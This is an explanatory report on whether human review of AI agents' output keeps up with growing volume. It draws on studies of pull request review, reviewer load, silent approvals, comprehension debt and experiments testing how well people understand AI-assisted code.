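# Whether human oversight of automated work keeps pace with automation

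## What oversight requires and how it falls behind

Human oversight of automated work means that people understand what a machine is doing on their behalf and use that understanding to direct, correct or stop it. For decades, researchers studied the problem of maintaining this oversight in aviation, nuclear power and industrial production. The same problem now arises with AI agents, which carry out many steps of a task by themselves, using tools such as a code editor or a browser. Organisations now use agents to write software, answer customers and process documents. Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems.

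Somebody is responsible for automated work, perhaps an engineering manager, a head of claims or a senior doctor. According to *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026), agents already act too fast and in too great a volume for the legally responsible person's span of control, even where one person oversees one agent. A name on an approval form does not show that the oversight is real. Gaube, Langer and colleagues warn in *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) that a badly designed arrangement can create an illusion of control, in which people are responsible for preventing harm but lack the means to do so.

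### Oversight, demand, capacity and gap

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) offers a definition of oversight that was written for AI research but fits other work. Someone has oversight of a process to the extent that they understand it and exercise informed control over it to get the outputs they want. To oversee a payment system, for example, a manager needs both the authority to halt it and enough understanding to know when to do so.

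Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, call approval of AI-written output meaningless if the approver doesn't understand it. They cite the example of the AI company Anthropic, which reported that its Claude models "led" 26% of its research and development work by August 2026. Work falls in this category when the model does most of a task from a high-level request while a human supervises, corrects its course and approves the outputs, whether or not the human understands the work.

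Chan and colleagues then distinguish several quantities that are easy to confuse. Oversight demand is how much oversight a process needs. The oversight gap is the difference between that demand and the oversight the process actually gets. Oversight capacity is the expertise, hours and tools available for oversight, whether or not anyone uses them. An organisation can employ experts and buy monitoring software but still skip the checks, to save money or through negligence, so counting reviewers does not measure the gap.

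Chan and colleagues track changes in demand for oversight rather than its absolute level, because people differ over how much speed and money they would give up for more assurance. But the person responsible for a particular process has to decide how much checking the work needs, because the gap between needed and actual oversight cannot be measured otherwise.

Automation can help oversight keep up. Agents that take over routine coding and experiments give people more time to check work. They leave extensive logs, often including written reasoning, which can make their work easier to audit than a colleague's. An employer can also monitor an agent continuously, which would be neither practical nor acceptable with staff. Automated checking tools may become better or cheaper than human reviewers, and agents may eventually make fewer errors than people.

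Chan and colleagues give at least as many reasons why the gap could widen. Agents produce more code, experiments and decisions per hour, all of which may need review. They may make errors more often than people do, or make errors that are harder to notice, and their results may be harder to follow. Companies may employ fewer people, which leaves fewer potential reviewers and could let a handful of individuals make dangerous decisions. The remaining employees do less of the work themselves and lose the detailed knowledge needed to find errors. Faster progress adds time pressure and raises the stakes of each decision. The time that automation saves may not go to oversight, since companies can use it to produce more.

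The optimistic case has a respectable precedent in compilers, which Chan and colleagues mention. Programmers who write in a high-level language do not read the machine instructions that a compiler generates from their code, yet they control more complex software than they could by writing those instructions themselves. People can understand a process without reading all of it, but the precedent depends on how reliable the unread layer is. Compiler bugs are rare, whereas agents often fail, and *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) lists misreading the request among the causes.

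### Pull requests and code review

Much of the evidence on oversight comes from software, where teams have a standard checkpoint called a pull request, which is a proposed change to a shared body of code. GitHub's *About pull requests* describes the stages on GitHub, a widely used site for storing and sharing code. A programmer makes the change on a separate branch, leaving the main code as it was, and then opens the pull request. Colleagues read the altered lines and comment on them, which is called code review, while automated checks run tests and scan for security problems. The author revises the change, and someone merges it into the main code once it has the required reviews and has passed the checks. An agent can also act as the author.

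Pull request review leaves dated records of proposals, comments and approvals, which researchers can count. The records do not show what the reviewer understood, since an approval after an hour's reading can look the same as one after a glance. Findings from pull requests should apply best to other work that arrives in separate pieces and waits for someone to approve it, such as insurance claims or draft contracts. They apply less well to continuous work, such as running a power grid, where nothing waits for approval.

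### Four ways to oversee

The phrase "human in the loop" is imprecise. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) points out that the human can be involved at quite different points in the work, and that each point provides different information and takes a different amount of time. The main options are to approve each action, review each output, examine a sample, or step in only when there is an alarm.

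When a person must approve each action, the agent pauses before it sends an email or alters a database, and the person allows or refuses the step. This check can prevent harm before it happens, but it requires the person's attention at every step. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) concludes that people cannot approve every action once agents carry out long, complex chains of actions. Frequent requests also cause approval fatigue, in which people pay less attention after seeing many requests that are nearly all harmless.

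Code review is a familiar example of reviewing each output. The reviewer sees the finished work but little of how it was produced, and the hours needed grow with the amount produced. Checking a sample of fifty items a week takes the same time whether the machines produce a hundred or ten thousand. Reviewers can estimate from a sample how common a fault is, but they miss most individual faults.

Stepping in only when an alarm goes off takes the least human attention while nothing happens, but it relies entirely on the alarm to detect problems. Some AI developers already work in close to this way. Bodkin and colleagues cite a scale of AI adoption by Boris Cherny, who created Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code. Cherny placed Anthropic at a stage where development runs automatically and people manage by exception.

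An agent's abilities limit the choice of oversight. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) argues that review after the fact is not enough on its own for irreversible actions, such as payments or emails to outsiders, where a mistake would leave an unacceptable risk. If the agent asks for approval only after it has acted irreversibly, the person is notified but has no control over the action.

Most organisations will need a mixture of types of oversight. Gaube and colleagues outline one for a hospital that uses an AI tool to detect bleeding on head scans. Radiologists check the tool's findings for individual patients, a senior radiologist audits decisions, and safety officers monitor the tool's performance over time.

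Practice among software developers is mixed too. Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed 17 experienced developers and found that much of their oversight came before the agent acted, when they set limits on it and planned the task with it. They also watched it work and reviewed the results. When reviewing proved hard, some took shortcuts, such as treating passed tests as a guarantee that the code was correct. The researchers conclude that developers aim for efficient rather than perfect oversight. Twelve of the 17 worked at Microsoft, the researchers' own company, so the interviews show that these habits exist but are weak evidence of how common they are.

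### What happens when output triples

Suppose a team has ten reviewers who each have 5 hours a week for code review, or 50 hours in all. Programmers and agents propose 200 changes a week, which allows 15 minutes per change. If a change needs 15 minutes of review on average, demand equals capacity, and there is no gap as long as the reviewers use their hours well.

Now the agents triple the team's output to 600 changes a week. Demand rises to 150 hours while capacity stays at 50. If nobody adds reviewers, the team can respond in one of these ways, or in some blend of them:

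| Response | Minutes per change read | Changes released per week | Released unread per week | Waiting after ten weeks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read everything faster | 5 | 600 | 0 | 0 |
| Read a third, release the rest | 15 | 600 | 400 | 0 |
| Hold each change until someone has read it | 15 | 200 | 0 | 4,000 |
| Slow production to the old rate | 15 | 200 | 0 | 0 |

Faster reading is the hardest response to detect, because every change still carries an approval and only the time spent per change shows the shortfall. Releasing two thirds of the changes unread is at least visible, and reviewers can infer something about the unread changes if they choose their third at random rather than picking the short, easy ones. If the unread changes are held instead, the backlog grows by 400 a week. After ten weeks, the whole team would need 20 weeks to clear it, even with no new work. Slowing production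 closes the gap but gives up the extra output.

The remaining option is to hire 20 more reviewers, but they would all have to learn the code first. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, recommends that organisations set a maximum sustainable load for each reviewer. When work exceeds that load, the system should add delay, pause low-priority agents or bring in more reviewers.

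A tripling is not an extreme assumption, since Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's engineers ship eight times as much code per quarter as they averaged in 2021–2025. With eight times the changes, the hypothetical reviewers would have under two minutes for each. The comparison is rough because the amount of code may not grow in step with the number of changes. The example also leaves out any help reviewers get from machines and treats all changes alike, though a spelling correction may take seconds to review and a new payment system days.

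### Too much to read and too hard to judge

The invented team's problem is volume, since any of its reviewers could judge any of the changes given enough time. The problem is different when output is too difficult for any expert to judge, however long they have. AI researchers have mostly worked on difficulty, and they call this work scalable oversight. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) defines it as supervising systems that may outperform people on most of the skills a task requires. In the paper's experiment, people who consulted an unreliable AI assistant did better on hard tasks than the assistant alone or the same people unaided. This result is encouraging about difficulty, but it does not show that people could do the same for 600 changes a week.

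Bodkin and colleagues argue that the volume of AI output threatens to overwhelm human oversight long before experts become unable to understand it. Whether oversight keeps pace with automation is first a question of volume. A problem is one of volume rather than difficulty if more hours from a competent reader would solve it. More reviewers, smaller samples or slower production can all help with volume, but they don't help if nobody can tell a good result from a bad one.

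Volume strains review outside software as well. In scientific publishing, according to figures collected in *Flow-by-Flow* (2026), authors who adopted language models increased their output of preprints by between 23.7% and 89.3%, depending on their field and background. About one in twenty papers accepted after peer review in 2025 at two leading computer science conferences, NeurIPS and USENIX Security, contained at least two references that were probably invented. *Flow-by-Flow* argues that review becomes nominal once volume persistently exceeds capacity, provided that reviewers or their organisations are blamed for errors, capacity grows slowly, and an open population of submitters can expand its output with little effort. A company can control volume more easily than a journal can, since it decides how many agents it runs and can tell them to stop.

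### The loss of practice

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) gave reasons to expect reviewers' skill to decline under automation. Bainbridge was writing mainly about industrial plants where automatic controls ran the process and human operators took over when something went wrong. Taking over requires skill, which fades without use, so an experienced operator who has only monitored for a long time may have become an inexperienced one. Operators' knowledge of the process fades too, because people learn it by acting and seeing the results, and recall best what they use often. Operators usually have to take over when the process is already going wrong, which is when they need more skill and a lighter workload than average. Bainbridge also reported a concern that the automated plants of the time relied on the skills of former manual operators, which later generations could not be expected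 to have.

Monitoring is not an easy job for unskilled workers either. Experiments had shown that after about half an hour, even highly motivated people cannot keep their attention on a display where very little happens. An alarm can alert operators to problems, but somebody still has to notice when the alarm fails. Requiring operators to keep a log does little to help, because people can write down numbers without taking them in. Bainbridge suggested having operators take manual control for part of every shift or practice on simulators. She also concluded that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need a human, may need the greatest investment in training.

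*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) applies Bainbridge's argument to AI agents, but not all of it transfers. The half-hour limit concerns watching displays, and someone reviewing a pull request can usually ask for more time, unlike an operator facing a runaway reactor. The loss of skill transfers more readily, because finding a fault in code draws on knowledge gained by writing code. Bodkin and colleagues quote an Anthropic employee who says of the days when everything breaks, "I realize I have no idea what I've been up to anymore." This fits Bainbridge's description of the operator well, though a single remark doesn't show how often this happens.

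*The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development* (2026) notes that people form a mental model of code as they write it. People who accept an agent's code can skip that step. The result is comprehension debt, the gap between what people understand of a system and what they need to understand to change or repair it. Ahmad (2026), in *Comprehension Debt in GenAI-Assisted Software Engineering Projects*, credits the term to Jason Gorman and stresses that the debt can grow even when the code is sound and every test passes.

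Comprehension debt also makes it harder to notice drift, which occurs when a running system, or the way people use it, gradually moves away from what its owners intended and approved. A reviewer who compares each change only with the previous version can approve every step without noticing the drift.

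## Measuring whether review keeps up with output

A shortage of review leaves many traces in ordinary records, unlike comprehension debt and drift, which leave few. Software teams usually already have the records below, and other organisations can often build rough equivalents. Each record is most useful as a time series that begins well before the organisation started using agents.

| Record | In software | In an insurance claims office |
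|---|---|---|
| Output per person | Pull requests and lines of code per programmer per month | Claims decided per handler per month |
| Active reviewers | People who reviewed at least one pull request that month | People who checked at least one colleague's decision |
| Load per reviewer | Pull requests divided by active reviewers | Decisions divided by active checkers |
| Share with any human review | Pull requests that someone other than the author reviewed | Decisions that a second person opened |
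| Comments per thousand lines | Human remarks on the changed code | Queries raised per hundred decisions |
| Approvals without comment | Approvals with no written remark | Sign-offs with no note |
| Time to review | Hours to the first human review, and from there to merging | Hours to the first check, and from there to payment |
| Reversals and repairs | Changes that someone later undid or fixed | Decisions that someone later overturned or corrected |

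Comments may be hard to carry over because many offices don't routinely write remarks beside the work. The measurements in this section all come from software development and AI research, so the last column is an untested suggestion.

### Output per person

The most complete set of these records comes from a mid-sized company that makes customer-support software for businesses. In June 2025 its chief technology officer set engineers the goal of using AI to double their productivity within a year, measured by merged pull requests per engineer per month. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) covers 196,212 pull requests from 802 developers there between January 2024 and April 2026. Because the company did not cap AI budgets and had many new projects, the researchers advise treating their estimates as an upper bound rather than an industry average.

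Output per active developer rose 2.09-fold, from 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. AI was only one possible cause, since the target itself might have changed how people worked. The researchers therefore compared each developer's output before and after first using an AI tool, then subtracted the change over the same months among colleagues whose AI use had stayed the same. Developers started at different times, so anything that affected everybody in a given month would cancel out. Economists call this method staggered difference-in-differences. It assumes that without AI, adopters' output would have followed the same trend as their colleagues', and the two groups' trends were similar before adoption.

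Starting to use AI raised a developer's output by about 12%, and the gain grew with use to a factor of about 1.5 by April 2026. The rest of the doubling came from a rise across all developers at once in early 2026, and the researchers could not tell how much of that rise came from AI. Two stricter methods put the average gain from adoption at 14% and 18%, neither statistically significant at the 5% level. He et al. argue that these methods understate a gain that grows with use.

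Programmers do not seem to have inflated the pull request count by splitting up their changes, though this is easy to do and a risk especially when the count is a target. The median pull request grew from 35 to 61 lines, and the share with ten lines or fewer fell from 31% to 22%. Line counts can also mislead, because AI tools may write wordier code than people do. This matters less for measuring oversight than for measuring productivity, because reviewers have to read the extra lines too.

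Output per person also leaves out growth in the number of people. The company's total pull requests grew 3.1 times, while pull requests per developer doubled.

### Reviewers and their load

While volume grew 3.1 times, the number of people acting as reviewers grew only 1.5 times. The load per reviewer therefore doubled.

A count of active reviewers gives equal weight to someone who approves one change a month and someone who reviews all day. It can rise because inexperienced people have started reviewing, even if experts spend the same number of hours on review. Averages per reviewer can also mislead. A few people at this company reviewed so much that they distorted the average, so He and colleagues relied on medians.

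Load per reviewer, as calculated here, counts the work waiting for each reviewer, whether or not anyone reviewed it. A team that stopped reviewing would show the same load as a team that read everything, provided its reviewers stayed on the list. At this company, the share of pull requests reviewed by a human fell over the period, so on the study's figures the number reviewed per reviewer rose roughly 1.6-fold rather than doubling. The calculation also ignores the size of pull requests, and the typical one had grown.

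### The share of work that a person reviewed

The share of pull requests with at least one human review fell from 89% to 68%. Over the same period, the share with an automated AI review rose from about 19% to 84%. Repeating this measurement requires excluding bots from the human reviewers, because they accounted for about 38% of the company's review records and counting them would have hidden the fall.

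Open-source projects give a more mixed picture. Bodkin and colleagues analysed 2,135 code repositories from 224 organisations that develop AI, as evidence for their proposal for comprehension audits, in which independent auditors test whether people understand their own finished work. They compared January to March 2024, when their methods detected no AI-written pull requests, with October 2025 to June 2026. The median regular contributor's code output rose by 183% between the first quarter of 2024 and the second quarter of 2026.

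| Who opened the pull request | Human-reviewed, early 2024 | Human-reviewed, June 2026 | Comments per thousand lines, early 2024 | Comments per thousand lines, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary accounts, no trace of AI | 77% | 79% | 3.96 | 1.82 |
| Ordinary accounts, traces of AI | none found | 71% | none found | 1.44 |
| Accounts that merged 300 or more in any quarter studied | 49% | 20% | 1.8 | 0.8 |

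Across all accounts, the review rate fell from about 76% in early 2024 to 68% in June 2026. Nearly all of that fall came from 42 high-volume accounts, which use automation to submit large numbers of pull requests. Their own review rate fell steeply, while their share of merged work rose from about 5% to 15%. Bodkin and colleagues defined this group by volume alone, so its members need not be using AI. The review rate barely moved for ordinary accounts without traces of AI. An organisation that tracks only the overall percentage could therefore wrongly conclude that all its reviewers had become careless. The size of the fall also depends on which projects are included. In the 332 repositories that were active in every quarter, the high-volume accounts' review rate fell less, to a quarterly median of 40%.

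The gap in review rates between pull requests with and without traces of AI depends on how one averages. When every pull request counts equally, the June rates are 71% with traces of AI and 79% without. Weighting each repository by its number of core contributors makes both rates 78%. A typical contributor's project therefore reviews AI-written work about as often as other work, and the gap comes from repositories that produce many pull requests with few core contributors. The first average is better for estimating how much code has gone unreviewed, and the second for judging whether teams treat AI-written work differently.

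The researchers found traces of AI in 17% of pull requests by the end of the study period, but they call this a minimum because several tools leave no trace. Some of the work in the "no trace" row is surely AI-written.

### Comments per thousand lines

By June 2026, the number of comments people wrote per thousand lines had fallen to 46% of its early-2024 level for pull requests without traces of AI, and to 36% of that same level for those with them. Bodkin and colleagues take this as a sign of reduced attention.

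The number of review comments per changed line fell, mostly because pull requests got longer. In early 2024, the average human-reviewed pull request had about 370 changed lines. By June 2026, the average was about 600 for those without traces of AI and 770 for those with them. Over the same period, comments per reviewed pull request fell by about a quarter in both groups, from about 1.45 to 1.1.

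Whether a fall in comments per line amounts to neglect depends on what the extra lines contain. The line count includes generated files and copied libraries, which few reviewers would read closely. If the extra lines are real logic, reviewers should have more to comment on, and the fall is worrying. A team can get a clearer answer by excluding generated files and tracking comments per pull request alongside comments per line.

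A study by He and colleagues found evidence in the other direction. Among pull requests by the same author in the same month, those the company had labelled as AI-written drew about 9% more human comments than the others, after adjusting for size.

### Approvals without comment

He and colleagues call an approval with no written remark a silent approval. The median reviewer wrote about three commented reviews a month throughout the period, while their silent approvals roughly doubled. Silent approvals still stayed near 50% of all pull requests because there were many more pull requests per reviewer.

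Combining the study's percentages with its growth in volume gives a rough picture of where the extra work went:

| What happened to the pull request | Of every 100 at the start | Of the 310 that replaced them |
|---|---|---|
| A person commented | 39 | about 65 |
| A person approved without comment | 50 | about 145 |
| No human review | 11 | about 100 |

The number of pull requests that people commented on rose by about two thirds, but output grew much faster. The number of pull requests with no human review rose roughly ninefold.

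A silent approval, meaning one without comments, is weak evidence of a careless review. The change may have been good, or the reviewer may have settled the difficult points with the author beforehand. A comment doesn't show that a review was careful either, because it can be trivial. A rising number of silent approvals per reviewer is more informative than any single approval, especially when the work has not become simpler.

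These review figures are also weaker evidence about cause than the output figures. The whole company moved to automated review at about the same time, so there was no unaffected group for comparison. He and colleagues present the trends as a description of one company, and its review might have changed for other reasons as well.

### Time to review

Waiting time gives an early warning that review is falling behind, but it can also improve when review hasn't caught up. As volume rose during 2025, so did the 90th-percentile time from first commit to merge for merged pull requests. It peaked near 66 hours and then fell in early 2026, which looks like a recovery.

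Among pull requests that received a human review with comments, however, the same threshold peaked near 114 hours. In 2026 it was still about 73 hours, up from about 63 before the rise. The company had let more work skip this kind of review, partly through AI review and automatic approval. Anyone tracking review time should keep a separate figure for each route and start timing at the first human response, since a bot may reply within seconds.

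AI-labelled pull requests took about 20% longer to go from first human review to merging than comparable ones by the same author, but did not go through more rounds of revision. The extra time might reflect closer reading or a longer wait, and the timestamps alone don't show which.

### Reversals and repairs

If thinner review had let many more faults through, developers should have been undoing and repairing more of their recent work. He and colleagues found no such increase. The share of pull requests that reverted an earlier change fell slightly across the company, and individual developers' shares did not rise after they adopted AI.

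The researchers also checked whether AI-labelled pull requests led to more repairs. Within seven days of merging one, developers were 5.3 percentage points more likely to open a bug fix in the same repository than after merging other pull requests. They were also 4.8 points more likely to open a new feature there, which suggests they were simply busier. After the researchers adjusted for how busy developers were, the difference in bug fixes was 0.3 points, which is indistinguishable from zero. The result at fourteen days was similar.

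The company cut the share of work that people reviewed by about a quarter, and quality did not suddenly drop. The quality results deserve as much weight as the fall in review. Much of the earlier review may have added little, the automated reviewers may have made up the difference, or the code itself may have improved. Less review widens the oversight gap only if the need for review has fallen by less, and on this evidence some of the lost review may not have been needed.

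A flat reversal rate can miss faults, though, because people revert a change only after noticing a fault and tracing it to that change. People who understand the system less well may do this less often, so the rate can stay flat while undetected faults accumulate. Teams can also patch a faulty change instead of undoing it, which agents make easy. The study estimates that bug-fix pull requests per developer grew 2.6 times with AI use, compared with 1.8 times for all pull requests. Without the company's issue tracker, the researchers could not tell whether these fixes repaired old faults or new ones.

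The follow-up check counted only fixes by the same author within two weeks. It would miss a colleague's repair, a security hole that an attacker finds a year later, or code that works but is hard to change. Also, if the share of changes that needed reversing stayed at one in fifty while a company tripled its output, the company would have three times as many changes to reverse.

He and colleagues conclude that their data are evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but they do not rule out slower harm. A team can learn more by tracing known failures back to the changes that caused them. Chan and colleagues propose recording how serious each defect was, how long it took to find and how much review the change had received. The team could then compare defect rates for commented, silently approved and unreviewed changes to see whether review was catching defects, provided the three groups carried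 similar risks.

Reversals are a weaker signal in work where errors often go unreported. A wrongly rejected insurance claim is reopened only if the customer appeals, and an overpaid customer has little reason to complain.

### The figures AI laboratories publish

AI companies publish many figures about their output and few about review. Anthropic reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged as of May 2026, up from low single digits before February 2025. It warns that its eightfold rise in code per engineer almost certainly overstates the productivity gain. In a March 2026 poll of 130 of its research staff, the median estimate was that AI had raised their output about fourfold, and Anthropic expects the true figure to be somewhat lower.

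Kwa (2026), a researcher at the AI evaluation group METR, concludes that under standard economic models, the eightfold figure would mean coding agents more than double a researcher's output, if each line were as good and as concise as before. The increase is smaller than eightfold because coding is only part of a researcher's job. Others at METR disagree with Kwa's conclusion. Similarly, in a METR (2026) survey of technical workers, the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI, but put the increase in the value of their work at only 1.4 to 2 times.

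OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) measures effort in hours of agent activity. By mid-August 2026, the company's research organisation was using 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work for every human workday, up from less than one before June. Experiments per active experimenter also reached a record in August, though the available computing power had grown as well. OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* reports that the company's coding agent, Codex, generates 99.8% of the tokens, or fragments of text, that AI tools produce inside OpenAI each week. That percentage shows which tool produced the text but not who made the decisions.

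Neither Anthropic's account nor *Research acceleration* gives the share of changes that a person reviewed. Anthropic reports that human code review has become a bottleneck but gives no figure. OpenAI's closest figure is that over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours needed at least one intervention. Bodkin and colleagues point out that an intervention rate does not distinguish someone who understood the code from someone who saw a bad result and asked for another try.

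In an unusually close outside review, METR staff spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic between August and October 2026, with about fifteen interviews and access to internal data. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that the company was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not have been surprised by a figure as low as 1.3 or as high as 3, and the estimate fell to 1.4 when it included other developers' models. METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI. Readers cannot check much of the reasoning because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

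Anthropic produces about eight times as much code as it used to, its staff estimate that their output has quadrupled, and its models may be improving twice as fast. These figures measure different things from different starting dates, but they suggest that the volume of code greatly overstates progress. All of that code still needs review. If the company gets twice the progress from eight times the code, it has more code to check for the same amount of progress than it did before.

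Even people with access to the same internal records can disagree about what those records show. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the models of July 2026 was low, but thought those models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

### What reviewers report

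Some of what these records leave out can be learned by asking reviewers. Newman, Bird and colleagues (2026), in *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*, interviewed 24 developers at a large multinational software company, most of them with heavy review loads. They then surveyed 2,590 people there in July and August 2026. Asked about the volume and pace of reviews, 56% found it harder to keep up than before AI-assisted programming and 22% found it easier. The survey also asked how often particular problems arose:

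| Problem in review | More often than before | Less often than before |
|---|---|---|
| The pull request was too large | 60% | 13% |
| The author could not explain a change | 49% | 26% |
| The review was less thorough than the reviewer wanted | 47% | 19% |
| The reviewer felt pressure to go faster | 42% | 13% |
| The code broke the project's conventions | 33% | 34% |
| A pull request was merged before the reviewer got to it | 19% | 14% |
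| The author's revision did not address the comments | 24% | 31% |
| The description lacked needed context | 20% | 47% |

According to the answers, descriptions have improved, authors respond to comments at least as well as before, and there was no clear change in unconventional code or in merges that bypassed a willing reviewer. The reported problems are mostly size, haste and authors who do not understand what they submit. One interviewee said of colleagues in a rush that "they want an approval, they don't want a review". Approval records would not show that pressure or the fatigue behind it. In the survey, 56% of respondents agreed that review drained them more than before.

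The survey results also make the comment counts harder to interpret. Most respondents (71%) said their reviews had shifted towards higher-level concerns such as design and intent. A reviewer who raises one serious objection to a design may do more good than one who corrects ten variable names, even with fewer comments. Among respondents who described how they used AI for review, 23% had it generate and post comments automatically, without edits. If those comments appear under the reviewer's name, a count of human comments will include them.

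Most respondents who used AI for review thought it made their reviews faster and better. Yet they had no less difficulty keeping up with the volume than respondents who did not use it, and slightly more on one measure. The interviews suggest that people turn to AI because their review loads are heavy, so this result does not show that AI causes the difficulty.

Only about 9% of the people invited to take the survey gave usable answers, and they relied on memory to compare the present with earlier work. The researchers drew their sample from people who had recently posted a comment on a repository, which leaves out anyone who only ever approves without commenting.

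Load per reviewer also doesn't account for how much effort each item takes. For *Who Pays the Review Cost?*, Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026) surveyed 239 practitioners with code review experience in 31 countries. Respondents were willing to review AI-written pull requests that had a clear purpose, a limited scope, evidence of testing, and a person who would answer questions and look after the code later. When these are missing, the reviewer has to supply them, and Rahman and colleagues call the resulting work "reviewability debt". Two forty-line pull requests count the same in every record above, but one may take ten minutes to review and the other an afternoon, because the reviewer must first work out what the change is for.

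## Measuring how much people still understand

Review records show whether people opened, commented on or approved a piece of work, but not what those people could do if the work failed. Mitchell and colleagues point out that someone who approves an agent's steps needs to know its goal and plan, what it has done so far, and how the next step could go wrong.

Good results are a poor substitute for testing people's understanding, because people can now produce working software that they do not understand. *Judgment-Centred Software Engineering Education* (Mahmoud, 2026) gives the example of a student who submits working code but cannot trace how it runs or adapt it to a new request. Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026) measured this in *(Im)Paired Programming*, an experiment with 54 computer science students. The accuracy of the finished code added almost nothing to their estimate of how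 well a student understood it, once they accounted for which AI tool the student used and how much web programming the student already knew.

The alternative is to test people directly. *Why and How to Do Science When AI Is Better at It* (2026) describes understanding as something people show when they explain, predict and contest claims. Someone who has to control a system may also need to repair it.

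### Four direct tests

| Test | What the person does | What it captures | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answering questions | Explains what a part does and why it is there | Knowledge of structure and purpose | Whether the person can act on that knowledge |
| Predicting behaviour | States what the system will do in a new case or after a change | A working mental model | Whether a correct prediction was a guess |
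| Finding a planted fault | Looks for an error that a tester has inserted | The ability to notice that work is wrong | Faults of a kind the tester did not think of |
| Repairing without AI | Fixes or extends the work unaided | The ability to regain control | Whether a failure came from poor understanding or rusty technique |

A claims office could test a manager's understanding by asking them to explain why the system rejects a certain type of claim, predict its decision on an unusual one, find the wrong decision in a batch of twenty, and decide a few claims by hand. Mahmoud also recommends asking for a change some time after the work is finished, to see whether people still understand it.

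### Answering questions

In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) tested how well developers learned a Python library that was new to them. They recruited 52 engineers, most of them junior, and chose at random who could use an AI assistant during a 35-minute task. The assistant had access to the participants' code and would write the correct answer if asked. Everyone then took a quiz they had known about in advance, without using AI.

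According to Anthropic's summary of the study, the AI group averaged 50% on the quiz and the group that coded by hand averaged 67%. The difference was 0.74 times the typical spread of scores, a measure known as Cohen's d (p = 0.01). If the scores follow a bell curve, the average person who coded by hand did better than about three quarters of the AI group. The AI group finished about two minutes sooner, but chance could easily explain that difference.

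The gap was widest on debugging questions, which matter most for oversight. People without AI ran into more errors during the task and had to fix them on their own, which may have taught them more.

AI users' scores also varied with how they used the assistant. Twelve relied on it to write or debug their code, and they averaged below 40%. Another twelve asked it for explanations or asked it only conceptual questions, and they averaged 65% or higher, about the same as people who coded by hand. Participants chose their own approach, so the more curious or capable ones may simply have asked more questions.

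The newsletter Engineer's Codex objects that the quiz did not test writing code, where AI helps most, and that the study measured what people absorbed from a short tutorial rather than lasting skill. The first objection matters little for oversight, because an overseer mainly needs to judge code. The second is fair, and Anthropic agrees that the study does not settle whether quiz scores predict longer-term skill.

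Learning a new library also differs from understanding one's own finished work. Balepur and colleagues studied that understanding in students who built a web game based on tic-tac-toe. Half of the students, chosen at random, had an agent that edited their code directly. The others had a chatbot that gave only generic snippets of up to five lines, so they had to write or adapt the code themselves. The students did not know that questions about the code would follow.

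Students with the agent finished sooner and produced more accurate games, but they scored much lower on twelve questions about their own code (d above 0.80). Novices who used the agent submitted code as accurate as that of stronger programmers but understood it less well, so the code's accuracy did not reflect the difference in skill.

Carefully reviewing an agent's code probably helps students understand it, but on this evidence not as much as writing it. Students who let the agent's edits through automatically averaged 62% on the questions, while those who accepted them file by file averaged 78%. These groups had only six and seven students, and the careful reviewers tended to know more from the start. They still scored below the average for students who had written the code themselves.

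### Predicting behaviour

In Balepur and colleagues' study, students who used agents did worse on three of the four types of question. The exception was prediction, where students saw part of their code and had to work out how the website would behave if that part changed. Students may be able to do this from general knowledge of web programming, without remembering anything about their own project. Each student answered at most three prediction questions, so the measure is coarse.

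This result is hopeful for oversight because it suggests that people who delegated writing the code could still work out the local effects of a change when they could see the code. It does not show that they could predict how a change would spread through a large system. Testing prediction at work also takes little effort, since people can write down what they expect before a change goes live and then compare it with what the system does.

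### Finding a planted fault

*The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development* compares three degrees of familiarity with code. The 35 participants were students, academic staff and professional developers. Each wrote one short Java program by hand and another with an AI chat, and only read the description of a third. The researchers then planted four faults in each of the participant's two programs and five in a ready-made version of the third, and asked the participant to find them without help.

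| | Code they wrote by hand | Code they produced with AI | Code they had never seen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faults found | 88.5% | 80% | 66.9% |
| Average time spent searching | 2 min 3 s | 2 min 33 s | 4 min 8 s |
| Estimated time per fault found | 32.5 s | 41.6 s | 87.2 s |
| Share of markings that were wrong | 2.4% | 3.4% | 12.7% |

Participants needed about 22% less time per fault in code they had written by hand than in code they had produced with AI (p = 0.043), though the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 1% to 38%. They were also faster in AI-assisted code than in unfamiliar code, and this difference was larger and much more certain. Prompting for code and fitting it together evidently taught them something about it.

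The test partly measured memory. Participants said they had remembered the original code for 59% of the faults they found in their handwritten programs and 34% of those they found in their AI-assisted ones. Because they took the test in the same session, the results do not show how much of either advantage would remain after a month.

On these small tasks, the AI was arguably worth using. It saved about ten minutes of programming, and the later search for faults took only half a minute longer, although participants also missed more of them. The balance could be different in a large system, where a missed fault does more harm and is harder to trace. Participants did not seem to use the time they saved for extra checks. Screen recordings showed no obvious difference in how they tested the two programs.

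The column for unfamiliar code may matter most to organisations, because reviewers often neither wrote the code nor prompted for it. Participants missed a third of the faults in unfamiliar code, despite searching it for twice as long as the code they had written by hand. Real reviewers would usually have read the code before, so this result is closer to a worst case.

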